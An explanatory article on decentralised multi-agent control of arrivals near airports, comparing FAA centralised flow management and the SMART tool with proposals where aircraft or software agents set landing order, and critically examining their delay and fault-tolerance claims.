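# Decentralised multi-agent control of air traffic near airports: how it works, how it compares with centralised control, and whether it tolerates faults

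## How arrivals are controlled today

Decentralised multi-agent control of air traffic is a family of proposals for managing aircraft near airports without a single central decision-maker. In this literature, an agent is a decision-maker that senses part of the situation and chooses its own actions. It may be an aircraft with its crew or a piece of software, which in some designs belongs to a fix, a named point in the airspace that flight plans pass through. Under decentralised control, several agents each decide from their own data and the messages they exchange, whereas under centralised control one authority or program gathers the data and decides for every aircraft in its area. Advocates of decentralised designs usually promise that delays will stay local and that the system will keep working when parts of it break. They are comparing these designs with the present system, which is less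 centralised than it looks from outside.

Human controllers on the ground watch aircraft on radar and direct them by radio. Each controller is responsible for one piece of airspace. Pilots must follow the controllers' instructions, but the pilot in command keeps final authority over the aircraft and may deviate from an instruction in an emergency.

### From the en-route centre to the runway

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control. An en-route centre, which manages high-altitude traffic over a large region, controls a flight during cruise. As the flight nears its destination, the centre hands it to the terminal radar approach control (TRACON), which looks after climbing and descending traffic, typically within about 40 miles of a large airport. The handover takes place near a metering fix, a point at the edge of the approach area where controllers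 time arrivals so that they reach the runway at a rate it can handle.

The FAA's scheduling program, Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM), predicts when each aircraft will reach the fix, puts the aircraft in sequence down to the runway, and gives each one a scheduled time. In an FAA example, three flights to Newark, New Jersey, are all due at the boundary between New York's centre and its TRACON at 11:00. TBFM leaves the first at 11:00 and moves the second to 11:05 and the third to 11:10. Controllers at the centre then delay the second and third flights by assigning a slower speed or a different altitude.

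An aircraft that cuts its speed by a tenth takes a ninth longer to reach the fix, so to absorb a ten-minute delay it must start slowing 90 minutes out. At 450 knots that is 675 nautical miles from the fix, often several centres away. A centre whose boundary lies close to the airport has much less room than that, so the FAA extended metering beyond the airspace of a single centre. When slowing down is not enough, controllers lengthen the aircraft's path.

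Under the FAA's *Chapter 11. Traffic Management Procedures*, controllers must deliver aircraft within one minute of the computed time. If an aircraft's countdown fluctuates too much to be usable, they may instead use miles-in-trail, a fixed distance between successive aircraft on the same route. This is cruder, because it imposes the same gap whether or not traffic conditions further along the route require it. The FAA's *Notice 7210.890 TBFM* presents metering as the better method because the program computes a trajectory for each aircraft. According to the FAA's *Section 25. Time‐Based Flow Management (TBFM)*, TBFM also gives controllers speed advisories, which are suggested speeds that would bring an aircraft to the fix on time.

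If the approach area still cannot take an aircraft, a controller tells the crew to hold. The aircraft then flies a racetrack-shaped path, called a holding pattern, over a fix. At lower altitudes, a standard circuit takes about four minutes, one for each of the two turns and two straight legs. If several aircraft must wait at the same place, the controller puts them in a holding stack, with one aircraft at each altitude and 1,000 feet between them. Usually the lowest aircraft leaves first, and the controller brings the others down a level, one at a time. The crews in the stack do not need to know one another's plans.

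Past the metering fix, the TRACON's controllers use headings, speeds and altitudes to merge streams from several directions into one line for the runway, putting the program's planned order into effect. For the last few miles, a controller in the airport tower takes over and clears each aircraft to land. If the runway is still occupied or the crew cannot see it in time, the crew flies a missed approach, climbing away to rejoin the queue, and the TRACON must find the aircraft a second place in the line.

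### Separation, wake and the runway

Separation is the minimum distance that aircraft must keep from each other, either horizontally or vertically but not necessarily both. The vertical minimum is 1,000 feet up to an altitude of 29,000 feet and 2,000 feet above that, although suitably equipped aircraft may use 1,000 feet up to 41,000. Horizontally, controllers with radar commonly keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart en route and 3 near airports. Without radar, they separate aircraft by time, and two aircraft on the same route at the same height must stay 15 minutes apart, or 10 where navigation beacons are plentiful. At 450 knots, ten minutes is 75 nautical miles, fifteen times the en route radar minimum, so airspace can remain safe after a radar failure but holds far fewer aircraft.

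The required spacing also depends on the sizes of the two aircraft. An aircraft's wings leave a pair of spinning vortices in the air, and those from a large aircraft can roll a smaller one that follows too closely. In the long-standing scheme of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, a heavy jet must stay at least 4 nautical miles behind another heavy jet, and a medium-sized jet at least 5 behind a heavy one.

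These distances determine the landing rate. At a final approach speed of 140 knots, a gap of 3 nautical miles lasts 77 seconds, which allows about 46 landings an hour, while a gap of 5 nautical miles allows 28. The landing order also affects the rate. Suppose four heavy and four medium jets all approach at 140 knots and land alternately, with a heavy first. The seven gaps total 29 nautical miles, so the last jet lands about 12.4 minutes after the first. If the four medium jets land first, the gaps total 24 nautical miles and the time falls to 10.3 minutes.

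The runway is usually the bottleneck for arrivals because normally only one aircraft uses it at a time, whereas elsewhere controllers can put aircraft at different heights over the same point. Controllers may shrink the standard gap between two aircraft when they can see both, or when the crew behind can see the aircraft ahead. Low cloud removes that option, which is why bad weather reduces capacity so much. In a simulation for SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, cutting the minimum radar separation from 3 to 2.5 nautical miles raised throughput at one Zurich runway by up to 14%.

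When aircraft arrive faster than they can land, a queue forms and continues to cause delays after the overload ends. If 40 aircraft an hour arrive at a runway that can take 35, five are waiting after an hour, and the last to arrive faces a delay of nearly nine minutes. If demand then drops to 30 an hour, the queue takes another hour to clear, so most aircraft arriving in that second hour are also delayed.

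### Four decisions inside "control"

"Who controls the arrivals?" has no single answer, because control near an airport consists of four decisions.

| Decision | What it settles | Who makes it today in the US | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | How many aircraft head for the runway in a given period, and when they leave | The FAA's national command centre and traffic managers at each facility, with the airlines | Hours |
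| Landing order | Which aircraft uses the runway next | TBFM drafts the order; centre and TRACON controllers settle it | Tens of minutes |
| Spacing | The gap behind the aircraft ahead | Mostly the approach controller | Minutes |
| Separation | That no two aircraft come closer than the minimum | The controller responsible for the airspace, or in some cases the pilots | Minutes to seconds |

Each of the four can be centralised or decentralised independently of the others, and current practice already mixes the two. On a clear day an approach controller may ask a crew whether they can see the aircraft ahead and, if they can, make them responsible for separation from it, while the controller still decides the landing order. Every airliner also carries a collision-avoidance system that works out an escape manoeuvre directly with the other aircraft's equipment, without input from the ground.

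Spacing alone can also be decentralised. In flight-deck interval management, a controller names the aircraft to follow and the gap to keep. Equipment on board then adjusts the speed to hold that gap, using ADS-B, a radio broadcast in which each aircraft reports its own satellite-derived position and speed. The controller is still responsible for separation. At an airport without a tower, pilots often announce their positions on a shared frequency and decide among themselves who lands first, so the landing order is decentralised. Flow may still be centralised if the FAA kept one of those aircraft on the ground earlier to relieve crowded airspace along its route. Conversely, if miles-in-trail were the only tool for managing flow, and each centre asked its neighbour for a wider gap whenever its staff felt overloaded, flow would be decentralised among the centres and controllers would still control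 everything else.

Each of the four decisions can be centralised or decentralised, which gives sixteen possible arrangements, and "decentralised control" could describe fifteen of them. The decisions also affect one another. The landing order changes the wake gaps, the wake gaps change the landing rate, and the flow plan depends on the landing rate. An agent that makes one of the four decisions may therefore still need information from whoever makes the others.

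### Traffic-flow management and SMART

Of the four decisions, the United States has centralised flow the most. Traffic-flow management matches demand to capacity hours ahead by delaying departures, spacing aircraft out or rerouting them. The FAA directs it nationally from the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. After a visit, the travel site The Points Guy described the job there as managing scarcity, since major airports have a limited number of runways even in the best weather.

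The main instrument is the ground delay program, which gives each flight bound for a congested airport a later departure time. The NBAA, the US business aviation association, gives a similar reason for metering, which is that a delay on the ground saves fuel and is safer than a long hold in the air. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's guide *Traffic Flow Management* points out that passengers experience the delay as a late departure, although the destination causes it. The airspace flow program is the equivalent for a crowded region of airspace, and the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* describes it as assigning arrival slots and matching departure times. In an emergency or a severe overload, the Command Center can order a ground stop, which halts departures.

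Airlines take part in these decisions. AVweb's *The Invisible Hand* describes collaborative decision making, in which the Command Center works with airlines and individual facilities to predict and balance traffic. In a ground delay program, the FAA decides how many aircraft arrive, but an airline has some say in which ones because it can swap its own flights among the slots it holds.

The central part is not a single system either. Under FAA policy, a flight with a departure time from a ground delay program should not be delayed further, except by spacing measures that the Command Center has approved. But at Newark in the 2010s, arrivals from nearby airports were delayed on average about 3.3 times as long as flights from farther away. Much of the difference came from poor coordination between the ground delay program and TBFM, which each delayed the same flights at different times. A comparison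 of a decentralised design with "the centralised system" should specify whether that means this patchwork or an ideal program with full information, because the patchwork is much easier to outperform.

The FAA is now trying to connect these pieces. In June 2026 it awarded Air Space Intelligence, a US software company, a 12-year contract worth $875 million, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). The contract covers two products, Flow Management Data and Services and Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes the first as the new technological backbone of the Command Center. SMART works inside it and uses its data to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, quoted in CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns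 of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, said the software shows a clash as much as 45 days ahead, and planners move some flights by five, seven or ten minutes to remove it.

SMART began limited operations on 21 September 2026, with flights at the three large Washington-area airports, and on 10 November the FAA announced its extension to the airspace of all 22 US en-route centres. The system uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington study the output and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center, which passes them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act. Of the four decisions, SMART affects only flow, and controllers remain responsible for separation.

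SMART is also not connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems that terminal and en-route controllers use to handle live traffic. Duffy gave this as his reason for ruling out SMART as a cause after a telecommunications failure led the FAA to halt departures nationwide on 13 November (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

SMART's early results are modest. By the FAA's own figures, it helped reroute 180 flights around Washington in its first 50 days, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day, and it saved 30 hours of flying in total. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight, including a planned 90-day evaluation period. Pope (2026) noted in *FAA expands SMART air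 traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* that the November announcement did not address their questions about safety testing and training.

### The two claims

SMART and decentralised control are both meant to stop local delays from spreading. In its June announcement, the FAA blames bottlenecks that have "ripple effects throughout the entire country". In its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, it promises adjustments that "clear a problem before it spreads", which depend on looking further ahead from one place. Nikumbh, Nathaman and Vartak proposed in 2011 that aircraft near an airport act as agents and arrange their own holding and landing. They argue that central routing lets small delays grow into regional congestion.

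The first claim to test is that decentralisation limits cascading delay, meaning delay at one place or on one flight that causes delay at other places or on later flights. A fair test has to separate the delay that a control method adds from the delay it did not cause. An aircraft that lands 40 minutes late will probably leave late on its next flight, whoever decided its landing order, and when aircraft are queuing for a runway, a delay to one also delays those behind it under any method.

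The second claim is that decentralised control tolerates faults; the 2011 proposal describes its system as "inherently fault tolerant". Fault tolerance is the ability to keep providing a stated service when stated parts fail, so the claim means little unless both are specified. The part might be a ground computer, a radio link, or an aircraft that broadcasts a wrong position, and the service might be keeping aircraft apart or keeping the runway at its full rate. A design could keep all aircraft safely separated after its ground computer fails but land only half as many an hour. It would then be fault tolerant for separation but not for landing rate.

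## Aircraft as agents in a holding stack

Nikumbh, Nathaman and Vartak (2011), in *Distributed Air Traffic Control*, propose that aircraft waiting to land manage the queue among themselves while the ground controller watches. Their main worry is that tired controllers can make fatal errors. They write that controllers work more than 16 hours at a stretch, but give no source for this figure.

This design lets the aircraft decide the landing order, one of the four decisions that make up control near an airport. It also affects flow, because any agent may change a route, impose a ground delay or alter the sequence. The paper does not specify who keeps the aircraft apart or who sets the gap behind the aircraft ahead, which is a large omission for a proposal about safety.

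### Why the aircraft and not the fix

Other researchers had already built systems with agents at fixes. Nikumbh and colleagues call the aircraft the obvious choice of agent near an airport, because events on board can force a last-minute change of plan. The crew knows about low fuel or an ill passenger before an agent at a fix does, since that agent has to wait for a message.

Their example fits this reasoning badly. In 2008, by their account, the pilots of a well-known airline bound for Hyderabad allegedly did not know that a new airport had opened there a few days earlier, and flew to Delhi and then Mumbai. They think a secure protocol for relaying notices between aircraft would prevent such errors. It might, but in this case the information the pilots lacked was on the ground, and an aircraft can relay only what another agent has already sent it.

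In this design, agents at fixes would manage the wider airspace and exchange messages with the aircraft agents in the stack. According to the paper, this guarantees the advantages of both. The paper does not describe the messages, or what happens when a fix releases aircraft faster than the stack can take them.

### The parts of the design

Each aircraft passes through nine phases: arrival in the airspace around the airport, the entry gate, the path, the holding pattern, the leg to the metering fix, the metering fix, final descent, the runway, and "backtrack", which in aviation usually means taxiing back along the runway. An aircraft's tasks depend on its phase, but the paper doesn't list them. The design also has no phase for a missed approach, when an aircraft breaks off its landing.

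On arrival, each aircraft gets a copy of the landing queue, with a buffer that limits how many aircraft the queue can hold. The paper gives no rule for the order of the queue. First come, first served is the natural guess, though it ignores the wake gaps that make some orders faster than others. The paper also doesn't specify what an aircraft does when the buffer is full. Some agent would have to make a flow decision, either keeping the aircraft further out or sending it elsewhere.

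Aircraft in the holding stacks then form groups by height. Those at nearly the same altitude make up system A, those above them system B, and so on upwards. The aircraft due to land first leads its group. How close in altitude the members of a group must be is an open question. A stack has only one aircraft at each altitude, so a group of two needs either an altitude band that spans several levels or two stacks side by side over different fixes.

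The leaders form a group of their own, which aircraft that have just taken off also join. Leaders receive information about these departing aircraft directly and relay it to the other members of their groups. When the lowest leader leaves to land, it hands the leadership to the next in line. The paper gives no reason for choosing this hierarchy, but it reduces the number of messages. Six aircraft that all communicate directly with one another need 15 links, while three groups of two, joined through their leaders, need six. However, information takes longer to arrive and depends on the leaders in between.

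Two software agents keep the aircraft informed. The Directory Facilitator gives each aircraft that joins a group a list of the other agents, with their positions, states and phases. The InProcess interfacing agent detects the aircraft and keeps the directory up to date. It also reads data from existing systems, such as an aircraft's flight management computer and the User Request Evaluation Tool, a US program that warns en-route controllers of conflicts.

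The fault-tolerance claim depends heavily on where these two agents run, which is not stated. If the directory is on one ground computer, an arriving aircraft needs that computer to find out which other aircraft are in the stack, so the system has a central part. If every aircraft carries a copy, the system needs a way to keep the copies the same.

The controller is also an agent, which the paper calls "the main passive supervision service provider". It holds the queue, overhears every decision and handles communication with the TRACON and the radars that monitor ground traffic. The design does not specify whether the controller may overrule the aircraft, or whether a crew should follow the controller's instruction or the queue when the two conflict.

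Finally, the TRACON reports arriving aircraft to the controller and takes over when the controller is absent. (US TRACONs already control arrivals, so "ATC" in the paper probably means the tower.) The paper presents this fall-back as a source of stronger fault tolerance, but it replaces only the controller, who mostly watches in this design. It does not replace the directory, the radio links or a group leader, which the queue depends on all the time. The paper also gives no test for deciding that the controller is absent.

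### Six aircraft, two landings and one arrival

An example shows how much the missing rules matter. Suppose Flights 1 to 6 are due to land in that order and are holding in two stacks at 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000 feet, with the odd-numbered flights over a western fix and the even-numbered flights over an eastern one. Assume that the queue is first come, first served, and that aircraft move down a level when the one below leaves, as they do today, although the design requires neither. Each cell of the table lists the leader first.

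| Moment | Queue | Group A, 7,000 ft | Group B, 8,000 ft | Group C, 9,000 ft | Who gets news only by relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 2 from 1; 4 from 3; 6 from 5 |
| Flight 1 has left to land | 2 3 4 5 6 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6 | 3 from 2; 5 from 4 |
| Flight 7 has arrived | 2 3 4 5 6 7 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6, 7 | 3 from 2; 5 from 4; 7 from 6 |
| Flight 2 has left to land | 3 4 5 6 7 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 7 | 4 from 3; 6 from 5 |

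At the start, all six aircraft and the controller have the same copy of the queue, and the directory lists each aircraft's position, state and phase. If Flight 2 reports that it is short of fuel, the message reaches Flight 6 in three steps, through Flights 1 and 5. The paper does not specify whether Flight 2 may then move itself to the front or needs Flight 1's agreement.

When Flight 1 leaves to land, all three groups change leader. Flight 2 takes over group A, which is the only hand-over the paper describes. But Flights 3 and 5 also move down a level, into groups that other aircraft lead, so Flight 4 now leads group B and Flight 6 leads group C.

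The timing of the hand-over is also an open question. If Flight 1 gives up the lead when it leaves the stack and then has to abort its landing, it climbs back towards a queue that no longer includes it. If it keeps the lead until touchdown, its crew has to relay messages during the final descent.

When Flight 7 arrives, the interfacing agent detects it and updates the directory, which sends Flight 7 the details of the other five aircraft. Flight 7 gets a copy of the queue and joins the end of it. For a short time, the aircraft probably hold two different versions of the queue, because Flights 3 and 5 learn about Flight 7 only when their leaders tell them. There is no rule for what an aircraft should do if it has to act in that interval. When Flight 2 leaves, all three leaders change again, and Flight 7, still last in the queue, becomes the leader of a group of one.

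Aircraft may instead be meant to stay at their levels until a group is empty. Then the first landing changes one leader, and the second empties group A and leaves Flight 3 as the lowest leader. This is less disruptive, but Flight 7 must either start a new group at 10,000 feet or fill an empty place below aircraft that will land before it. Both readings fit the text, so a programmer would have to choose one, and the two would need different messages and fail in different ways.

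### The Mumbai simulation

Nikumbh and colleagues simulated the system at Mumbai airport, which has two crossing runways, one for landings and one for take-offs. They used artificial traffic and randomly drew the causes of route and flight-plan changes (a Monte Carlo method). Over 25 runs, the system handled an average of about 38 flights an hour. It dealt successfully with 86.67% of the flights whose paths had changed, without human intervention.

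The rate of 38 aircraft an hour is hard to interpret. If all of them were landings, they came about 95 seconds apart, which at 140 knots is 3.7 nautical miles. Ordinary radar and wake separation minima would produce a gap of about that size under any method of control. If the figure includes take-offs, the landing runway was much less busy. Without knowing the spacing that the paper assumed, we cannot tell from the rate whether the agents helped.

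A different problem with the 86.67% figure is that the paper does not define successful handling. It could mean that a flight landed, that it landed without coming too close to another aircraft, or that it landed on time. The paper also does not explain what happened to the other 13.33%, which is two flights in every fifteen whose paths changed. Perhaps a controller stepped in, or some of these flights lost separation. Those possibilities have very different implications for the "complete human (passenger) safety" promised in the abstract.

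The simulation did not test the claims about delay and regional congestion that make the proposal interesting. The authors report no delay figures and did not run a centralised scheduler on the same traffic. *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (2025) does compare its method with both centralised and decentralised schemes, in a study where the Chicago, Indianapolis and Atlanta en-route centres negotiate over 30 flights. The earlier simulation also could not have shown regional congestion, because it included only one airport.

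There is even less evidence on fault tolerance. The random events changed routes and flight plans, but the paper reports no run in which a radio failed, a leader disappeared or the directory stopped. Only the design supports the word "inherently".

They are fairly open about how early the work is. They do not expect acceptable results in every scenario, and they write that the system "needs to be rigorously tested". They also say they are confident that it can extend to similar problems elsewhere, but the 25 runs do little to support this.

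### The satisficing rule

It is also unclear how the simulated aircraft made decisions. The reference list includes a multi-agent architecture for air traffic control by Hill, Archibald, Stirling and Frost, but the citation numbers are wrong. The text cites that work for the Monte Carlo draws, and cites an aircraft charter company's website for the exchange of data between agents. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the simulated aircraft used the Hill architecture.

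Unlike the 2011 design, the architecture has an explicit rule for choosing an action. Stirling (2005) rejects optimisation as a basis for cooperative air traffic control. In standard game theory, each agent maximises a score for its own outcomes. Stirling argues that such scores cannot express "situational altruism", the willingness to give way when doing so will help another agent.

The replacement is satisficing, which here means accepting any option whose benefits are worth its costs. Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby (2008), in *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents*, give the exact definition. An agent scores each option u twice. Selectability, S(u), measures how well the option serves the goal, and rejectability, R(u), measures what it uses up or puts at risk. Each set of scores adds up to 1 across the options. The agent keeps every option for which

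S(u) ≥ q × R(u)

where q is a number that the agent can adjust. Lowering q lets more options through, which makes it easier to find one that the other agents will also accept. In their example a buyer compares five cars, with performance and reliability counting for a car and cost counting against it. Maximising a total score picks out a single car. The satisficing test with q = 1 keeps three, and the buyer can drop one of those because another is just as good and cheaper.

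An aircraft's options are manoeuvres. Masci, Moniz and Tedeschi (2008), in *Services for Fault-Tolerant Conflict Resolution in Air Traffic Management*, explain that a manoeuvre's selectability rises with the quality of the route and its rejectability with the risk of collision. Each aircraft has a rank and adjusts the selectability of its manoeuvres to the preferences of nearby higher-ranked aircraft, but it judges collision risk only in its own interest.

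When two aircraft are on crossing paths, the lower-ranked one prefers to turn if the other prefers to keep its heading, and otherwise prefers to keep its own. Suppose the higher-ranked aircraft gives 0.8 to keeping its heading and 0.2 to turning. The lower-ranked aircraft's selectability is then 0.8 for turning and 0.2 for keeping its heading. If its rejectability is 0.3 for turning and 0.7 for keeping its heading, only the turn passes with q = 1, so it gives way. Now suppose the higher-ranked aircraft prefers to turn and gives that option 0.9. The lower-ranked aircraft's selectability for keeping its heading rises to 0.9, which exceeds its rejectability of 0.7, so it flies straight on and avoids an unnecessary turn.

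Both sets of scores add up to 1, so S(u) cannot be smaller than R(u) for every option, and at least one manoeuvre always passes when q is 1 or below. The test therefore ranks the available manoeuvres against each other and cannot show that all of them are dangerous. Lowering q is a compromise in a negotiation about money, but when R measures collision risk, lowering q means accepting more risk. If the higher-ranked aircraft in the example is undecided, at 0.5 each way, the other must still turn when q = 1, but at q = 0.7 it may also keep its heading.

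The rule has done well in simulation. Masci and colleagues tested it in two dimensions. In one test, up to 14 aircraft started on a circle with a radius of 50 nautical miles and headed for the opposite side, so that all their paths crossed the centre at the same time. No aircraft lost separation. In another, two streams crossed at right angles, and separation held however many aircraft the researchers added, though traffic flowed less efficiently as numbers grew. *Satisficing game theory for distributed conflict resolution and traffic optimisation* (Nanni, 2007) describes tests of a three-dimensional version on traffic samples from Italy's air traffic service.

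None of this work addresses holding stacks. In *A cooperative multi-agent approach to free flight*, Hill, Johnson and colleagues (2005) designed their method for flight between airports, where they consider centralised control impractical. In *A Satisficing Approach to Aircraft Conflict Resolution*, Stirling, Archibald and colleagues (2008) allowed their simulated aircraft to change only heading, at constant speed. Aircraft between airports are going to different places, and a small turn usually gets two of them past each other. Aircraft in a stack are already separated by altitude and are all waiting for the same runway. They have to settle which goes next, and changing heading does not help with that.

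The rule also assumes that every aircraft has current data and that no two aircraft have contradictory data, as Masci and colleagues point out. If messages go missing, two aircraft on a collision course can each conclude that the other has to move. The copies of the queue in the 2011 design have the same weakness. After the second landing in the example above, Flights 3 and 4 are both at 7,000 feet. If Flight 4 has missed a message and its copy puts it ahead of Flight 3, both may leave for the runway at once.

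## Agreeing on a landing order

A central scheduler only has to find a good landing order, but aircraft that settle the order among themselves must also make sure they all hold the same one.

### The best order

Researchers usually treat the first problem as an optimisation. Each aircraft i has a preferred landing time Pᵢ. It also has an earliest time Eᵢ, which it can reach at top speed, and a latest time Lᵢ, which depends on how slowly it can fly and how long it can hold. The weight wᵢ sets how much a minute of its delay counts. Sᵢⱼ is the minimum time between aircraft i and a later aircraft j. The scheduler looks for landing times xᵢ that

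minimise the sum of wᵢ × max(0, xᵢ − Pᵢ) over all aircraft,

subject to Eᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ Lᵢ for every aircraft,

and xⱼ ≥ xᵢ + Sᵢⱼ whenever i lands before j.

*Real-time optimal delay minimization algorithms for aircraft on a same runway* (Lin and Yang, 2026) uses this form with equal weights. *Decentralized Aircraft Landing Scheduling at Single Runway Non-Controlled Airports* (Ding, 2007) also penalises early landings. The spacing rule applies to every pair of aircraft, because two landings still need their full gap when a take-off uses the runway between them.

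The best landing order can change when one more aircraft arrives or when delays are weighted differently. At 140 knots, a medium jet must land 129 seconds behind a heavy one, while either type can land 77 seconds behind a medium one. Suppose a heavy jet is due at noon and a medium jet 30 seconds later, and neither can arrive early. If the heavy jet lands first, the medium one is delayed by 99 seconds. In the other order the heavy jet is delayed by 107, so it should land first. Now add a second medium jet, due one minute after noon. The total delay is 245 seconds with the heavy jet first and 231 with it last, so it should now land last. If each second of the heavy jet's delay counts double, perhaps because it carries more passengers, it should land first again.

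Some schedulers limit these jumps. Ding describes constrained position shifting, in which no aircraft may move more than a set number of places from its first-come-first-served position.

Ten aircraft can land in 3.6 million different orders. According to *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization of Multi-Objective Runway* (2025), the general problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. But schedulers usually plan only 20 to 30 minutes ahead, which at 46 landings an hour means 15 to 23 aircraft. Lin and Yang's algorithm also takes advantage of the fact that aircraft fall into a few wake classes. It found the optimum for 100 aircraft on two closely spaced runways, one for landings and one for take-offs, in under 10 seconds, while the commercial optimiser CPLEX did not find it within an hour. Computing time is therefore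 a weak reason to split the calculation among aircraft.

### OASIS: many agents, one sequencer

OASIS, a system built for Sydney airport, had a software agent for each arriving aircraft, but a single program set the landing order. Ljungberg and Lucas designed it to help the Flow Director, the controller who set Sydney's landing sequence (*The OASIS Air Traffic Management System*, 1992). The Flow Director usually settled an aircraft's landing time before it came within 120 nautical miles, about 20 minutes from touchdown. Other controllers kept the aircraft apart. All the agents ran on the ground and followed their aircraft by radar.

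An aircraft agent has three parts:

- The predictor estimates when the aircraft will reach points along its route, from performance data for its type and the latest wind estimate. It repeats the calculation at maximum and minimum speed, which gives the sequencer a range of possible landing times.
- The monitor compares the predictions with the aircraft's actual progress. Radar shows directly whether an aircraft has left its path or altitude, but an aircraft that is merely late may be flying too slowly or may have met a headwind. The monitor therefore passes its observations to a shared wind agent, which compares several aircraft.
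- The planner takes the assigned landing time and looks for ways to meet it by changing speed, path or altitude, or by holding.

The sequencer finds the order with an A* search, which builds an order one aircraft at a time. At each step it extends the partial order with the lowest score, which is the penalty so far plus an estimate of the penalty still to come. If the search has to stop early, the sequencer returns the best order it has found, with any missing aircraft added at the end, first come, first served.

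A human, the Flow Director, still chooses how to carry out the plan. If an aircraft must be delayed by six minutes, OASIS may suggest slowing it from 300 to 230 knots or holding it for six minutes at a radio beacon. The Flow Director can choose either or ignore both.

Ljungberg and Lucas illustrate this with three Boeing 737s and one runway, where landings must be at least three minutes apart. S1 and S2 come from the south and N from the north. Each can land at most a minute earlier than its undisturbed time. The last column of the table shows an option they do not discuss.

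| Aircraft | Undisturbed landing | OASIS plan (delay) | No speeding up (delay) | S2 before N (delay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 01:01 | 01:00 (0 min) | 01:01 (0 min) | 01:00 (0 min) |
| N | 01:02 | 01:03 (1 min) | 01:04 (2 min) | 01:06 (4 min) |
| S2 | 01:03 | 01:06 (3 min) | 01:07 (4 min) | 01:03 (0 min) |
| Total delay | | 4 min | 6 min | 4 min |

Ljungberg and Lucas compare two plans with the same landing order but totals of four and six minutes. The saving comes entirely from bringing S1 forward by a minute, which lets the other two land a minute earlier as well. The order S1, S2, N also gives a total of four minutes, so the stated goal does not determine which aircraft lands second. A single sequencer can break the tie any way, but separate computers would all have to break it the same way.

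The planners then work out the instructions. S1 already flies almost straight to the airport, so it cannot shorten its path by the necessary 7.5 nautical miles and must speed up from 300 to 320 knots. N can fly 7.5 miles further or slow to 280 knots. Holding would delay N too much, because a hold normally takes at least four minutes. S2 can fly 23 miles further or slow to 260 knots. Suppose the Flow Director chooses the speed changes, and N passes the beacon a minute late. Its monitor detects the delay, its planner returns the speed to 300 knots, and N still lands at 01:03. After a larger error, N would have to go back to the sequencer for a later slot, and S2's slot would have to move too.

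In simulation, OASIS handled samples of Sydney's peak traffic with 65 arrivals in 3.5 hours, or about 19 an hour. This was a moderate load, since the same paper gives Sydney's best rate as 60 landings an hour on two crossing runways.

Ljungberg and Lucas call the design "inherently robust", much as the 2011 proposal describes its shared queue. They argue that if one aircraft agent fails, the agents for other aircraft keep working. This is reasonable for aircraft agents, but every aircraft depends on the same sequencer, and every instruction reaches the Flow Director through the same interface agent. The design also assumes that messages between agents always arrive. They report no test in which any agent failed.

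Losing the sequencer would probably not cause trouble at once. Rao and Georgeff (1995), describing a later version, explain that the sequencer keeps its order until all the aircraft have landed or the next one can no longer make its time, rather than recalculating whenever the wind changes. Aircraft agents could therefore keep steering towards the times they already had. However, the first new arrival would have no slot, and the Flow Director would have to go back to sequencing by hand. The human is the main backup, and OASIS is decentralised only as software, since one program and one person still decide the order.

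OASIS seems never to have entered regular service. The Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute was developing it "for initial use by Sydney ATC", according to Australian Aviation's *Artificial Intelligence To Aid Airport Traffic Flow* (1991). By 1995 it was running in parallel trials at Sydney on live radar data, with up to 70 or 80 agents at a time. The developers' description, *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, reports that the prototype completed its operational tests that April and that a commercial version, HORIZON, was planned for late 1997. But *The Potential for Intelligent Software Agents in Defence Simulation* (Lucas and Goss, 1999), co-written by one of the OASIS designers, still listed it as a prototype. When Flight International later reported on a new sequencing programme at Sydney, the airport was using Maestro, a French scheduling tool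 that the 1992 paper had listed among OASIS's rivals.

### Same rule, different data

Without a shared sequencer, each aircraft could run the same program to work out the landing order for itself. This works only if every aircraft starts from the same data.

Suppose jets A and B approach from different directions, each 100 nautical miles out at about 300 knots, and the rule is first come, first served. A's computer predicts that A will land at 12:00:00 and B at 12:00:02. B has measured a tailwind one knot stronger than the figure A's computer uses for B, which gets B there four seconds sooner over 100 miles. B's computer therefore predicts that B will land at 11:59:58 and A at 12:00:00. Both computers have calculated correctly from the data they have, but each puts its own aircraft first, so both aircraft take the noon slot.

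An optimising rule has the same weakness, and it can be worse, because the best landing order no longer switches at the point where two aircraft are due together. If the medium jet in the earlier example is due 27 seconds after the heavy one, landing the heavy jet first gives the least total delay (102 seconds against 104). If it is due 25 seconds after, landing the medium jet first is better by the same two seconds. So if the heavy jet's computer has 27 seconds and the medium jet's has 25, each aircraft will fly as if it were first. They would reach the runway about 25 seconds apart, when the medium jet should be 129 seconds behind the heavy one because of its wake.

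A safety margin in the rule doesn't prevent disagreement. Suppose the program treats any difference in arrival times under ten seconds as a tie and lets the lower flight number go first. Two computers can then disagree about the order if one calculates a difference of nine seconds and the other eleven. The aircraft have to agree on the inputs or on the result before any of them acts.

### Priorities for pieces of airspace

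Heymann, Meyer and Resmerita base the agreement on a set of priorities in *An Agent Based Framework for Control of Merging Air-Traffic*. They divide the arrival airspace into cells and allow only one aircraft in a cell at a time. On entry, each aircraft announces a list of paths it could fly to the runway, including detours and holding loops, with the time it would enter each cell. Two paths conflict if they put two aircraft in the same cell at the same time.

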